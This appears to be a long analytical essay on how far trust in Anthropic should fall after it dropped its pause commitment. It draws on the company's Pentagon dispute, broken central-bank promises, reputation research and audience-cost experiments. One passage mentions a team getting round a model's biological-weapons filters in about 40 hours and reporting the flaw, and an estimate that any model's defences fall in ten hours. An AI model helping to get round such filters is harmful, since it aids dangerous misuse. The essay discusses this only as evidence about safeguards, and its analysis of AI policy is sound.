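In the same week it dropped the pause commitment, Anthropic resisted pressure from a different source. American defence and intelligence agencies had used its model, Claude, since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes what happened next, mostly from undisputed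 evidence.

Anthropic's terms for military users allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits and could not directly see how the Pentagon used the model. In the autumn of 2025, the Pentagon asked it to replace all its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two prohibitions. Dario Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that existing law did not account for how AI would change surveillance. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

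On February 24, 2026, the day Anthropic published version 3.0 of its safety policy, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree to supply Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk" and stop it from working with the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners or any other agency, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to comply. Amodei publicly refused on February 26, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide that kind of access.

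The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to end all commercial activity with the company. The Pentagon then cancelled its contracts with Anthropic, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they were worried. The company feared that, if the measures stood, it would lose at least half its revenue from defence-related clients and several billion dollars of its total 2026 revenue.

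Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. Judge Rita Lin in California blocked the measures in March and ruled for the company on August 27. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, denied it a fair process and misused the supply chain law. Hegseth had proposed treating the company as essential to national security days before he called it a threat. A senior Pentagon official was still negotiating on March 4, after the formal designation, and wrote that the two sides were "very close". The government conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model.

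The federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result under the other law on September 25, in a 2–1 decision. The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that Claude posed a risk covered by the statute, according to *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026). Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The two sides had also argued over whether the contract barred Claude's use in a military operation then under way overseas. The majority concluded that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because of the company's opinions on AI regulation.

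Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) quotes her view that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". The California ruling remained in force. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The request was still pending in November, when Morse (2026) argued in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it.

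Anthropic's critics object to the restrictions themselves. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepted that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but argued that a supplier of vital AI creates uncertainty in military operations when it reserves control over lawful uses of its product. The appeals court's majority likewise held that the president and the defence secretary should weigh such risks. But CCIA, a technology trade association, complained in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widened the definition of a supply chain risk and left contractors uncertain. An observer can agree with Thayer and still count the refusal as a kept commitment.

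### What the refusal implies about a pause

Anthropic's two decisions look inconsistent if pressure is measured on a single scale. If the Pentagon's threat rated 8 and the pause commitment failed at 7, Anthropic's breaking point would have to be both above 8 and no higher than 7. Perhaps the pause involved more pressure. Anthropic stood to lose several billion dollars by refusing the Pentagon, but it could have lost its place among the leading labs by pausing, possibly for several years. Or a lab may have different breaking points for different sources of pressure.

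Both are probably true, and several details favour the second. Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon and keep training, so its rivals gained a customer but no extra time to develop their models. The refusal also won Anthropic allies, including OpenAI and Google employees who filed a brief on its side in a personal capacity. And Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions in the same negotiation, so it resisted some of what the Pentagon wanted more than the rest.

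Conviction may explain the difference, since people give up a promise much sooner when they no longer believe in it. Anthropic told the California court that dropping the last two limits would "erode the very purpose" for which its founders had created it. Nobody leading the rewrite of the safety policy felt that way about the pause, and Karnofsky had come to think that slowing down alone would be a mistake.

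The refusal is therefore good evidence that Anthropic will keep its limits on how customers use Claude, even when a government threatens it. It is much weaker evidence of whether the company would pause. An observer who believed Anthropic always gives in to commercial pressure should drop that belief, but the dispute doesn't show the company letting competitors get ahead.

The court cases will also affect how much pressure a lab faces the next time it refuses a government demand. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reported that Anthropic, in asking for a rehearing, argued that the appeals ruling would expose American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. If the ruling stands, every lab will know that the government can lawfully exclude a supplier over its terms of use. Anthropic would then have shown more resolve than many people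 expected but also made its next refusal harder, as in Drazen and Masson's model. The government could use the same threat against a lab's commitment to pause. If the military came to depend on a lab's models and the lab withheld a new one because its safeguards were not ready, officials might try to force the lab to release it while rivals moved ahead.

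## Checking the calculation against broken monetary promises

In the earlier example, one reversal lowered an observer's forecast from 72 to 57 percent, but the promise-keeping rates behind those figures were invented. Central banks have broken several prominent promises, and there are some records of what people believed before and after. If those people stopped believing the bank altogether, or trusted it as much as before, it would be wrong to expect only a partial loss of trust.

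### The Swiss franc floor

Investors buy Swiss francs when they are frightened, and during the euro crisis of 2011 they bought so many that Swiss exports became very expensive abroad. On September 6 the Swiss National Bank (SNB) announced that it would "no longer tolerate" a rate below 1.20 francs per euro, in a press release quoted in *On the Singular Control of Exchange Rates* (2017). It promised to buy unlimited euros to enforce this floor. Traders believed it immediately, and the rate rose from about 1.11 to above 1.20 within the day (*Recovering Risk-Neutral Moments from Options*, 2026).

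To keep the promise, the bank had to create francs and buy euros whenever demand for francs rose. By 2014 it held about $480 billion in foreign currency, roughly 70 percent of Swiss GDP, according to *A central bank strategy for defending a currency peg* (2020). The Swiss economy gave the bank little reason to stop. Money and Banking's *A Swiss Lesson in Time Consistency* points out that deflation had nearly ended and growth was between 1 and 2 percent. But the euro weakened late in 2014, and the bank had to intervene again in December. Dewet Moser, an SNB official, recalled that defending the floor "would consume more and more resources, with no end in sight" (Moser (2015), in *A new chapter in monetary policy implementation*).

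On January 5, 2015, the bank's chairman, Thomas Jordan, called the floor "absolutely central," as Swissinfo's *SNB Officials Eating Words Risk Long-Lasting Market Indigestion* reported. A week later his deputy called it a "pillar" of monetary policy. Three days after that, the bank dropped it without warning and the euro fell to 0.97 francs. At that rate, a Swiss firm selling a machine for 1,000 euros would have received 970 francs instead of 1,200. The bank's foreign holdings lost about 78 billion francs, or 12 percent of GDP.

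Researchers disagree about how firmly traders had believed the promise. They can estimate this from the prices of put options, which give the owner the right to sell euros at a set price. An option to sell below 1.20 francs was worth exercising only if the bank gave up that floor, so its price reflected how likely traders thought the bank was to do so. Hertrich and Zimmermann (2015), in *On the Credibility of the Euro/Swiss Franc Floor*, put the chance of a break within three months at nearly 50 percent from the autumn of 2014, but their model implied that traders expected a lower floor of about 1.15 rather than the end of the policy. They compare this with Urban Jermann's estimate of only 10 to 20 percent for the same months, which came from a different model. Mirkov, Pozdeev and Söderlind (2016), in *Toward Removal of the Swiss Franc Cap*, found no significant shift in option prices beforehand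 and concluded that markets had not anticipated the exit.

The calculation predicts a modest loss of trust from either starting point. In the main example, a steady institution keeps 85 percent of its costly promises and an opportunistic one keeps 40 percent. At those rates, an observer who gave the floor an even chance of surviving would lower her forecast for the bank's next costly promise from 50 to 43 percent. One who gave it an 80 percent chance would lower hers from 80 to 70 percent.

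On the day of the exit, Karsten Junius, a bank economist who had worked at the International Monetary Fund, said the SNB's credibility had "suffered a bit" and predicted that "verbal interventions will hardly work any more", according to Treasury & Risk's *When Central Bankers Eat Their Words* (2015). While the floor was in place, speeches containing the phrases "utmost determination" or "unlimited quantities" had made traders less uncertain about the future exchange rate, according to *Verbal interventions and exchange rate policies* (Mirkov, Pozdeev and Söderlind, 2019).

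About a year after the exit, however, Swissinfo reported that the central bank's credibility in global markets appeared intact. The euro had held at around 1.08 francs since the previous summer, and an economist took this as evidence that traders still listened when the bank warned that it might intervene. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the central bank was also charging commercial banks negative interest on their deposits. That makes francs less attractive to hold and could have steadied the rate even if nobody trusted the central bank's statements.

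The floor was only a tool for reaching the bank's main goal, price stability, which it defines as inflation below 2 percent a year. In August 2015 Jordan told a conference that inflation expectations had remained "well-anchored", and he concluded that people still believed in that goal (Jordan (2015), in *The Impact of International Spillovers on Inflation Dynamics and Independent Monetary Policy*). A month later the IMF's *Switzerland* (2015) urged the bank to make sure that people did not come to expect very low inflation permanently. By December 2016 the IMF (2016) thought the economy had withstood the shock relatively well, and it expected inflation to turn positive in 2017. These sources show no clear sign that the broken promise damaged belief in the inflation goal, though the most direct testimony comes from the bank itself, which had an obvious interest in saying that people still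 believed in it.

### Australia's yield target and its 2024 date

In March 2020, as the pandemic shut down the economy, the Reserve Bank of Australia (RBA) promised to hold the yield on three-year government bonds at around 0.25 percent. A bond's yield is the annual return from holding it until it matures. The yield falls when the bond's price rises, so the RBA could keep it low by buying bonds. Later that year the RBA switched to a bond maturing in April 2024 and lowered the target yield to 0.1 percent. Most traders took this as a strong commitment to hold the yield there until the bond matured.

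Traders tested the target early in 2021, when good news about vaccines made higher interest rates more likely. The bank bought A$7 billion of bonds and raised the fee it charged traders who borrowed them to bet that their price would fall. In March the governor, Philip Lowe, said, "We are not considering removing the target". The yield on the targeted bond went back to 0.1 percent. But other three-year interest rates, which the bank was not holding down directly, stayed above the target because traders still expected it to raise rates before 2024, despite its forecast.

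On October 27, 2021, new figures showed inflation at 3 percent. The RBA's *Review of the Yield Target* describes what followed. The bank bought none of the target bonds on Thursday or Friday because Lowe wanted the board to review the policy the following week. Traders concluded the promise was over. Between late Thursday morning and Friday's close, the yield rose from 0.24 to 0.77 percent, which would have cost an investor with A$100 million of the bonds about A$1.3 million. The board formally ended the target on November 2.

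Athanasios Orphanides, an economist at MIT, thought the bank had created much of the pressure itself. In November 2020 it had also begun buying longer-term bonds, and in 2021 it expanded that programme three times while the economy was recovering. The extra stimulus meant it would have to raise interest rates sooner, which made the yield target harder to defend (Orphanides (2023), in *Monetary Policy Tools with Near Zero Policy Rates*). By the earlier test for excuses, a bank in this position can't blame outside events for everything.

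The bank admitted to "some reputational damage" and called the effect on its credibility "an open question". Market prices suggest that traders had largely stopped believing its promise before the exit. Between the inflation figures and the formal announcement, the target bond's yield rose by about 0.4 percentage points, while other three-year rates hardly moved. Traders in those markets had already stopped assuming that rates would stay low until 2024.

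A second promise did more harm. From late 2020, the bank said it would not raise its main interest rate until inflation was sustainably between 2 and 3 percent. It said at first that it did not expect this for at least three years, and later "until 2024 at the earliest". The date was a forecast attached to a condition, but many people heard a promise that rates would not rise before 2024, and they thought the bank had broken its word when it raised them in May 2022. In a separate review of this guidance, the RBA acknowledged "considerable reputational damage" and accepted that it could have done more to stress the condition. Anthropic's pause commitment caused a similar dispute, because the impression its staff gave was more prominent than the company's written right to amend its policy.

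This damage lasted at least several months. In November 2022, The New Daily's *RBA moves to regain public trust after interest rates advice damages reputation* (2022) still described the bank's review as a first step towards regaining trust. The government replaced Lowe when his term ended in September 2023, though by then high inflation and rising mortgage payments had given people other reasons to be unhappy with him.

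Belief in the inflation goal may have weakened too. Orphanides reports that union officials surveyed in 2022 expected inflation to be well above 3 percent two years later. He attributes this to the bank's generally loose approach to its target. But inflation had reached 5.1 percent by March of that year, and central banks in almost every advanced economy were missing their targets. Nobody can tell from the survey how much the broken promises contributed.

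### Britain leaves the exchange rate mechanism

Britain joined the European exchange rate mechanism (ERM) in October 1990, promising to keep the pound within 6 percent of 2.95 German marks. The government hoped to benefit from the reputation of Germany's central bank, which had a far better record on inflation. When Britain joined, its short-term interest rates were about six percentage points above Germany's. By mid-1992 the gap had almost closed, partly because investors feared a devaluation less and partly because German rates had risen.

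Those German rates also caused the pressure. Germany was using them to fight inflation after reunification, and Britain had to keep its rates high to support the pound despite a recession and unemployment near 10 percent. On September 16, 1992, Britain spent billions buying pounds, raised interest rates from 10 to 12 percent and announced a further rise to 15. Traders kept selling because few believed that a government would impose 15 percent on a shrinking economy for long, and Britain left the mechanism that evening.

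Paul Masson studied the episode in *Gaining and Losing ERM Credibility* (1995), using an approach similar to his and Allan Drazen's model of French devaluation. In both, investors judge how tough the government is and how close unemployment has brought it to giving in.

Invented numbers can illustrate how credibility is gained and lost this way. Suppose investors initially think there is a 50 percent chance that the government is tough. In ordinary times, a tough government has a 1 percent chance of devaluing in any month and a weak one has a 10 percent chance, so the overall risk is 5.5 percent. After a year without a devaluation, investors are 76 percent sure that the government is tough. Then unemployment rises, and the monthly risks become 10 percent for a tough government and 40 percent for a weak one. The overall risk is now 17 percent, about three times what it was at the start, even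 though the government's reputation has improved. If the government devalues that month, investors' confidence that it is tough falls to 44 percent, slightly below where it was a year earlier.

Within a month of leaving the European Exchange Rate Mechanism in 1992, the British government had replaced its exchange rate promise with an inflation target. Bond prices implied that investors kept expecting inflation above the target until the Bank of England gained its independence in 1997. Some of that doubt dated from the high inflation of earlier decades, so the exit did not cause all of it. The governing Conservatives also lost their reputation with voters for managing the economy better than their opponents, and had not recovered it when they lost the 1997 election.

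### The Federal Reserve and a laboratory test

The Federal Reserve lost credibility much more gradually during the inflation of the 1970s. In *Evolving Reputation for Commitment*, Robert King and Yang Lu (2022) used professional economists' inflation forecasts to infer how likely people thought the policymaker was to stick to a plan. By their estimate, this reputation declined as inflation rose and took years to recover, during and after Paul Volcker's campaign to bring inflation down. The estimates depend on their model, and another model might attribute the same forecasts more to oil prices. The decline resembles the earlier example of ten small weakenings.

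John Duffy and Frank Heinemann (2021) tested promises in a laboratory experiment, described in *Central Bank Reputation, Cheap Talk and Transparency as Substitutes for Commitment*. Volunteers repeatedly played an inflation game in which the central banker could gain by surprising the other players. Reputation was a poor substitute for binding the central banker in advance. Letting the central banker first announce a nonbinding policy helped only slightly, and the benefit often faded.

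This is a reason to doubt the chain-store model's prediction that an opportunist will behave well as long as its reputation is valuable. If real opportunists give in sooner, they should keep their commitments less often than the 40 percent assumed in the main example, and one reversal should lower the forecast further. With a rate of 10 percent, the forecast fell from 63 to 31. But volunteers playing for small sums have less to lose than a bank or an AI lab, so the experiment probably understates the effect of reputation.

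### How far belief fell, and in what

| Promise | Exit | Evidence of lost belief | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss floor under the euro | Sudden, by choice | An economist expected the bank's statements to stop working | Little sign of it after about a year |
| Australian yield target | Undefended for two days, then dropped | The bank admitted "some" damage, and market rates had already moved | The bank left this open in 2022 |
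| Australian guidance on rates | Softened in stages, then overtaken by a rate rise | The bank admitted "considerable" damage | At least six months |
| Britain's place in the ERM | Forced out in a day | Investors expected inflation above target, and voters turned against the government | Up to five years, with other causes |
| Low inflation in the United States | Gradual | Forecasters expected higher inflation | Years |

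In all of these cases, people neither stopped believing the institution completely nor carried on as before. That agrees with the calculation, but it is a weak test. Nobody measured how likely people thought the banks were to keep their promises in general, before and after the broken one, so these cases can't show whether a drop of 15 percentage points is too large or too small.

The two-type calculation applies a single forecast to every costly promise an institution makes, but the monetary cases suggest that trust falls most in promises like the broken one. After 2015, a second Swiss floor would have been much harder to believe in than the bank's commitment to low inflation. The RBA warned that its experience could weaken "any future commitments of this nature", and its board now considers another yield target unlikely. The breaking-point method fits this pattern better. In that method,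 a failure at pressure 7 ruled out relying on the lab at that level again but did not change trust in promises at pressure 4 or below. An observer who uses the single forecast will probably trust easier promises too little and a repeat of the failed promise too much.

Britain is a partial exception. Its exchange rate promise was the government's main method of controlling inflation, so when it failed, people had no separate commitment to believe in until ministers announced one. The Swiss bank had defined price stability in 1999, long before it introduced the floor, so it could drop the floor without changing that definition.

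### Whether the manner of exit mattered

The Reserve Bank of Australia ended three policies in about six months, which allows a rough comparison. Its purchases of longer-term bonds ended smoothly in February 2022. The bank had committed to only a few months of purchases at a time and had explained in advance what it would consider before each decision. But stopping also broke no promise, so the ending may have been smooth more because the commitments were short than because the bank handled the exit carefully.

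The bank withdrew its guidance on interest rates fairly gently. In November 2021 Lowe said that a rise before 2024 was possible, and in April 2022 the board stopped describing itself as "patient". This was more orderly than two days of silence in the bond market, yet the bank described the damage as worse, probably because households with mortgages had heard the 2024 date, while the yield target mattered directly to a smaller group of professionals. If so, the number of people relying on a promise mattered more than how smoothly the bank withdrew it. However, the bank's descriptions of the damage, "some" and "considerable", come from two separate reviews and are not measurements.

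Swiss officials argued that they had to abandon the floor without warning. According to investingLive (2015), Jordan said the bank could not have changed its message before changing the policy, or left gradually. Any hint would have let traders sell euros to the bank at 1.20 francs and buy them back for less once the floor was gone. Moser added that the bank could not let anyone learn of the decision early without harming its reputation. On this view, reassurances given days before the exit were part of defending the floor, and listeners should have given them little weight.

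AI labs can't easily use that defence, because nobody can drain a lab's reserves after learning that it is reconsidering a pause commitment. Anthropic could have told outsiders in 2025 that some of its staff wanted to replace the commitment, at the risk of embarrassment and perhaps some resignations. A lab that keeps repeating a promise while preparing to withdraw it therefore deserves a lower likelihood ratio than a central bank that does the same.

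Anthropic's exit looks better when compared with Australia's. For most of September 2021, the target bond's yield was close to zero, well below the 0.1 percent the bank had promised, so the board could have ended the policy with little disruption. Senior staff had discussed ending it in July, partly to avoid being forced out later. The bank now thinks an earlier end would have been appropriate, and its board agreed that it should have discussed in advance what to do if the target rapidly lost credibility. Anthropic, by contrast, openly withdrew its commitment before it fell due. People who depended on the pause still lost it, but they had almost nine months to look for other protection before the company announced that its models had crossed the new threshold for automated research.

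### Limits of the comparison

A central bank can prove itself often. Australia's board set interest rates almost every month, and although few of those decisions were difficult, a bank fighting inflation may face several hard ones in a year. In the main example, a reversal lowers belief in an institution's steadiness from 70 to 37 percent. If the institution then kept two difficult promises, belief would rise to 55 and then 72 percent, slightly above where it began. A lab may face the decision to pause only once, so it may not get the chance to recover as quickly as Swissinfo described.

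Central banks also have legal mandates, which outlast any particular policy or governor. *Tolerable Inflation, Intolerable Uncertainty* (2026) models a public that learns a bank's type, such as steady or opportunistic, from its conduct, while that type may change. Learning reduces doubt about the bank only to a minimum, which depends on how often institutions allow the type to change. If a bank has a 1 percent chance of turning opportunistic in the next year, even people who are certain it is steady today can be only 99 percent sure it will be steady a year from now. For a lab with a 10 percent chance, the limit is 90 percent. California's law, which lets labs choose their own thresholds, does much less to keep a lab's aims stable than a mandate does for a central bank.

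A broken monetary promise is also hard to hide. Everyone could see the franc's new price within minutes, but a lab might train past its own threshold for months before outsiders found out. The monetary cases therefore show how people react to reversals they know about, but not how many reversals they miss.

Central banks can check market prices every day to see whether traders believe them, and researchers can look up the same prices years later. Even with those prices, estimates of the risk that the Swiss floor would break ranged from 10 to nearly 50 percent in its last months. A Bank for International Settlements paper, described in Fox Business' *Swiss Franc Shock of 2015 Came as No Surprise for Some*, concluded only that the probability of a break had never significantly exceeded 50 percent. Those prices were set by people with large sums at stake. The nearest equivalent for Anthropic's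 pause commitment was a play-money market with a few dozen participants, so an observer should put a much wider range around her own estimate.

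## Which other promises to doubt, and what penalty to apply

When the Swiss National Bank gave up its exchange rate floor, people had more reason to doubt any new floor it announced than to doubt its inflation goal. An observer of AI labs has more to consider, because Anthropic's reversal might lower her trust in its other promises, in its rivals' pause promises, or in both. She also has to decide whether to penalize the company.

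### How far a bad reputation spreads

Lenders can seize little from a government that stops paying, so economists traditionally argued that governments repay to protect their reputation, because a country that defaults will struggle to borrow in its next bad year. Kehoe and Cole (1997), in *Reviving Reputation Models of International Debt*, described a gap in this explanation: a country that can save abroad could keep the money it owes, invest it, and draw on the savings in bad years. A good reputation with bankers then benefits the country only temporarily, which is not enough to make it repay.

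In *Models of Sovereign Debt*, Cole and Kehoe (1998) call a reputation *partial* if conduct in one area affects trust in that area only. With a *general* reputation, a government that looks untrustworthy in one relationship loses trust in its others too. To use invented numbers, suppose a country owes 100 and would lose 60 if lenders shut it out. If its reputation is partial, it defaults. If its reputation is general and a default would also scare off foreign companies whose factories are worth 70 to it, it would lose 130 by defaulting, so it repays. In Cole and Kehoe's model, a general reputation can support a large amount of debt.

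A pause commitment has the same weakness as the debt. A lab may have to pause only once, so it loses little by breaking the commitment if people merely doubt its next one. The lab would have a stronger reason to keep its commitment if it expected customers to start doubting its privacy terms as well. But an observer needs evidence that conduct on one issue predicts conduct on another before she extends her doubt to those terms, even if the doubt would be a useful deterrent.

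In *Revisiting Reputation*, the political scientists Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo (2015) looked for such evidence in records of 2,332 military incidents between countries from 1816 to 2001, including threats and shows of force. They treated a country's reputation as damaged if it gave in without fighting, and let the damage fade over ten years. After adjusting for how often each country got into disputes, they found that a country that had given in the year before was more than twice as likely to face a new challenge as one that had not given in for a decade. When they left out challenges from the country it had given in to, the increase fell from over 100 percent to about 60 percent, so onlookers were also drawing conclusions, though weaker ones.

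The subject of the dispute mattered more. A country that had given in over territory was more than fifteen times as likely to face a new territorial challenge the next year. Giving in over something else had a far smaller effect on territorial challenges, not clearly distinguishable from zero. Part of the increase after giving in over territory may reflect borders that stay in dispute for decades. A change of leader made no detectable difference, which is a reason to give a lab little credit for putting someone new in charge of its policy.

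Other scholars had searched the records of past crises and found few leaders who judged an opponent by whether it had backed down before. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo reply that past conduct matters before a crisis begins, because it shapes beliefs about what the opponent cares about. Before Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982, its foreign minister reasoned that Britain had preferred negotiation to force in colonial disputes since Suez in 1956, most recently in Rhodesia, and concluded that it would not fight. Although he had relied on the right kind of case, he was wrong, and Britain sent a fleet and retook the islands.

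### Doubt should follow the cause

A good rule after a reversal is to identify its cause and doubt other promises that the same cause could break. Competition, for example, threatens any lab's promise if keeping it would let rivals get ahead.

Suppose an observer thinks there is an even chance that competition is strong enough to make labs break most of their pause promises. Labs keep 20 percent of these promises if competition is that strong and 80 percent if it isn't, so she gives any one lab a 50 percent chance of keeping its promise. Then one lab drops its promise. This is four times as likely if competition is strong (80 percent against 20), so she is now 80 percent sure that it is. The chance she gives a different lab of keeping its promise falls to 32 percent (80 percent of 20 plus 20 percent of 80), although that lab has done nothing.

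The same news should barely affect her trust in a policy that protects whistleblowers, because such a policy doesn't slow a training run. If labs keep 90 percent of these policies when competition is strong and 95 percent when it is weak, her forecast falls from 92.5 to 91 percent.

The calculation assumes that competition caused the reversal. If she thinks the lab was equally likely to have reversed for reasons specific to itself, her forecast for the rivals falls only to 41 percent. The more she blames competition, the less she should hold the reversal against the lab's character, and the less she should rely on other labs' pause promises. Someone who excuses Anthropic because of the race cannot consistently keep trusting Google DeepMind to pause. Labs therefore have a reason to blame competition, since their rivals then share the loss of trust.

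*How International Reputation Matters* (LeVeck and Narang, 2017) makes a similar point about alliances. In their theory, a country's past violations help predict its reliability only if such violations separate reliable allies from unreliable ones.

Holden Karnofsky's forecast for the other labs was lower than 32 percent. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he wrote that he did not believe any frontier company would pause or slow down significantly on its own because of such a policy. He had inside knowledge of one of these policies, but he was also defending a decision that looks better if every other lab would have made it too. OpenAI's partial halt in August 2026 and the delay Anthropic announced in November do not clearly prove him wrong, since OpenAI's main stoppage lasted two weeks and Anthropic has so far committed to only six weeks.

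More reversals should lower the forecast further, but by less each time. A second independent reversal would take it from 32 to 24 percent. The AI Safety Index found that four labs had weakened or voided their pause pledges, and four independent reversals would bring the forecast for a fifth lab to just over 20 percent. If three of the labs were copying the first, the right figure is closer to 32 percent. Mowshowitz expects Anthropic's decision to leave other labs less willing to make sacrifices for safety. If he is right, the reversal weakens their promises as well as revealing how weak they already were.

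Competition is only one possible cause, and others point to different promises.

| Main cause of the reversal | Promises to doubt more | Promises to doubt little |
|---|---|---|
| Competition | Any lab's promise to pause or delay | Whistleblower protection, publishing a framework |
| A target nobody can reach | The same target at every lab | Safeguards already in operation |
| Poor drafting | Promises written at the same time or from the same template | Later promises with narrower, tested goals |
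| Leaders no longer believe in the promise | Others that the same leaders have stopped defending | Those they have recently defended at a cost |
| A habit of dropping promises that become inconvenient | All of that lab's costly promises | Other labs' promises |

The second row describes Anthropic's old security goals. In a reply to Karnofsky's post, Oliver Habryka recalled warning people that China would steal the weights of any very powerful American model. They answered that Anthropic had committed to preventing this, and that OpenAI would surely do the same if it could be done. Because they trusted Anthropic's promise, they also trusted OpenAI's security. They should have stopped trusting both when Anthropic conceded that it could not meet the goal alone. It is unclear how common this mistake was. Another commenter had discussed the same level of security with funders, policy researchers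 and people in government and had never heard them mention Anthropic's policy, though it may still have influenced some of them.

Safeguards already in operation are different. Karnofsky credits the old policy with making Anthropic's models harder to *jailbreak* (trick into giving forbidden help), because it got many departments to work on a problem they would otherwise have neglected. Anthropic could do that work without letting rivals catch up. Habryka doubted the result. He guessed that about ten hours' effort would get past any model's defences, but said he might be wrong. Someone whose team had found a way round the biological weapons filters said that it took about 40 hours and that the team had reported the flaw, which was then patched. Weak filters would be more a reason to doubt Anthropic's competence than its willingness to keep promises.

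Habryka extended the doubt to all "if-then" commitments. He declared the method dead and argued that the AI safety community had wasted talent and money on it that should have gone to pressing governments directly to slow AI development. Karnofsky accepted that some founding hopes for the method now look untenable, but he had seen even less political support for slowing down immediately. He also thought that testing for dangerous abilities and adding matching safeguards had changed how companies behave. Anthropic's reversal supports Habryka's doubts about promises to stop, but labs have installed safeguards, which supports Karnofsky's view of promises to test and protect.

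Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee quoted by Mowshowitz, suggested another distinction. He thinks that Anthropic follows, and will continue to follow, whatever its published policies require at the time, and that people should criticise it loudly if it doesn't. But he said that its record looks "quite bad" on things its supporters believed it had promised forever. Thomas isn't a neutral source, but his distinction is useful because outsiders can check it against the text of the policies, and it gives recruits a reason to discount assurances about what a policy will say in two years.

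### What voters do to leaders who go back on their word

Penalising a lab is a separate decision from lowering one's forecast that it will keep its other promises. A penalty is an action that harms the lab's interests in response to the reversal, such as turning down a job there, cancelling a contract or criticising the company in public. It is meant to influence what this lab and others do next time.

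Political scientists call the domestic version of such penalties *audience costs*. James Fearon developed the idea in 1994 to explain why anyone believes a threat of war. Suppose a leader would lose 3 by fighting, so her threat to fight looks like a bluff. If she would lose 5 by backing down, because voters would punish her, she would rather fight, and a foreign government that knows this will take the threat seriously. In the same way, the prospect of anger over a broken promise can make a lab's promises more believable.

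Historical records understate these costs because leaders avoid making threats they expect to abandon. Tomz (2007), in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, avoided this problem by surveying the public about hypothetical crises. He found that people disapproved of empty threats under a wide range of conditions. Levy, McKoy and colleagues (2015), in *Backing Out or Backing In?*, report that the penalty in his study was 16 percentage points of approval, and that 72 percent of respondents disapproved because the president had said one thing and done another.

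Tomz studied threats to act, but a pause commitment is a promise not to act. Levy and colleagues tested both. They asked 2,226 Americans about a president's response when one foreign country invaded another. Some read that he had threatened to send troops, and others that he had said the United States would stay out. He then either kept his word or did the opposite, and in some versions he explained that new information had changed his mind.

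| What the president said and did | Approval | Change from a president who kept his word, with the same outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Said he would stay out, and did | 51% | – |
| Threatened to send troops, but did not | 29% | −22 points |
| The same, citing new information | 65% | +14 points |
| Threatened to send troops, and did | 53% | – |
| Said he would stay out, but sent troops | 41% | −12 points |
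| The same, citing new information | 51% | −2 points |

The penalty for breaking a promise to stay out was smaller, and it nearly disappeared when the president cited new information. Levy and colleagues suggest that people may have understood "stay out" as "stay out for now", in which case sending troops later would not clearly contradict it.

Belief in the country's promises recovered less. After the president broke his promise to stay out, the share of respondents who thought other countries would be unlikely to believe future American promises rose by more than 30 percentage points, and new information reduced this effect only modestly. Respondents could approve of his decision and still expect others to trust the country less.

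The idea of testing new information came from Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz, who published a similar experiment in 2012. As Levy and colleagues describe it, 39 percent of people approved of a president who made a threat and then backed down because of new information, while 33 percent approved of one who never got involved. The difference was too small to rule out chance, but there was no sign of a penalty. Levendusky and Horowitz also found that views of the leader's competence strongly influenced whether people punished him, and changing course for a good reason can look competent.

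Both experiments made the excuse unusually easy to accept. Respondents read that the president had received new intelligence and that military experts agreed with him. When Levy and colleagues tested the two separately in a later survey, each reduced the penalty, and the intelligence reduced it slightly more. A lab normally supplies both the evidence and the judgement of what it means. Anthropic's inconclusive biology tests were new information of this kind, but by Karnofsky's account the poor prospects for regulation were not. Scholars also still dispute how much audience costs matter outside surveys, where people have concerns besides a president's consistency.

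### Whether an honest revision should cost anything

Habryka and Mowshowitz would penalise Anthropic, even though neither thinks it should have paused just because its policy required it to. The commentator 1a3orn noticed that critics of the change talked about duties and broken promises, while its defenders talked about consequences. Habryka answered that both sides were right, and that punishing broken promises has good consequences too. No court enforces a voluntary promise, so most of the pressure on a lab to keep one comes from the anger of people who relied on it.

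Karnofsky disagreed with penalising companies simply for revising a commitment. He thought it made them afraid to make mistakes or admit them, and reluctant to change rules that weren't working. He wrote that "it should be hard to change good policies for bad reasons," but he didn't want every policy change to be hard regardless of the reason. He wanted people to judge each revision on its merits, without presuming that loosening a commitment is bad. The change had taken him about a year of effort, and he would have liked somewhat less resistance, but still some.

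Research on how people judge persistence gives his worry some support. In experiments by Dorison, Umphres and Lerner, onlookers saw people who stuck with a failing course of action as more trustworthy than people who cut their losses, and entrusted them with 29 percent more money. A lab might reasonably conclude that it will be trusted more if it refuses to change course. But the onlookers were partly right. In a further experiment, the people who persisted returned 15 percent more money, so persistence was some evidence of trustworthiness even when it was a poor decision.

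A deeper problem with Karnofsky's proposal is that it would make promises pointless. Observers can judge a lab's conduct on its merits even if it has promised nothing. If they also judge each broken promise only on the merits of breaking it, the lab is as free as if it had never promised. Mowshowitz complained that Karnofsky treated the outcry as another reason to abandon commitments, when the prospect of an outcry was what had made them commitments. There has to be some presumption against breaking promises, though it need not be strong enough to keep a bad policy in place.

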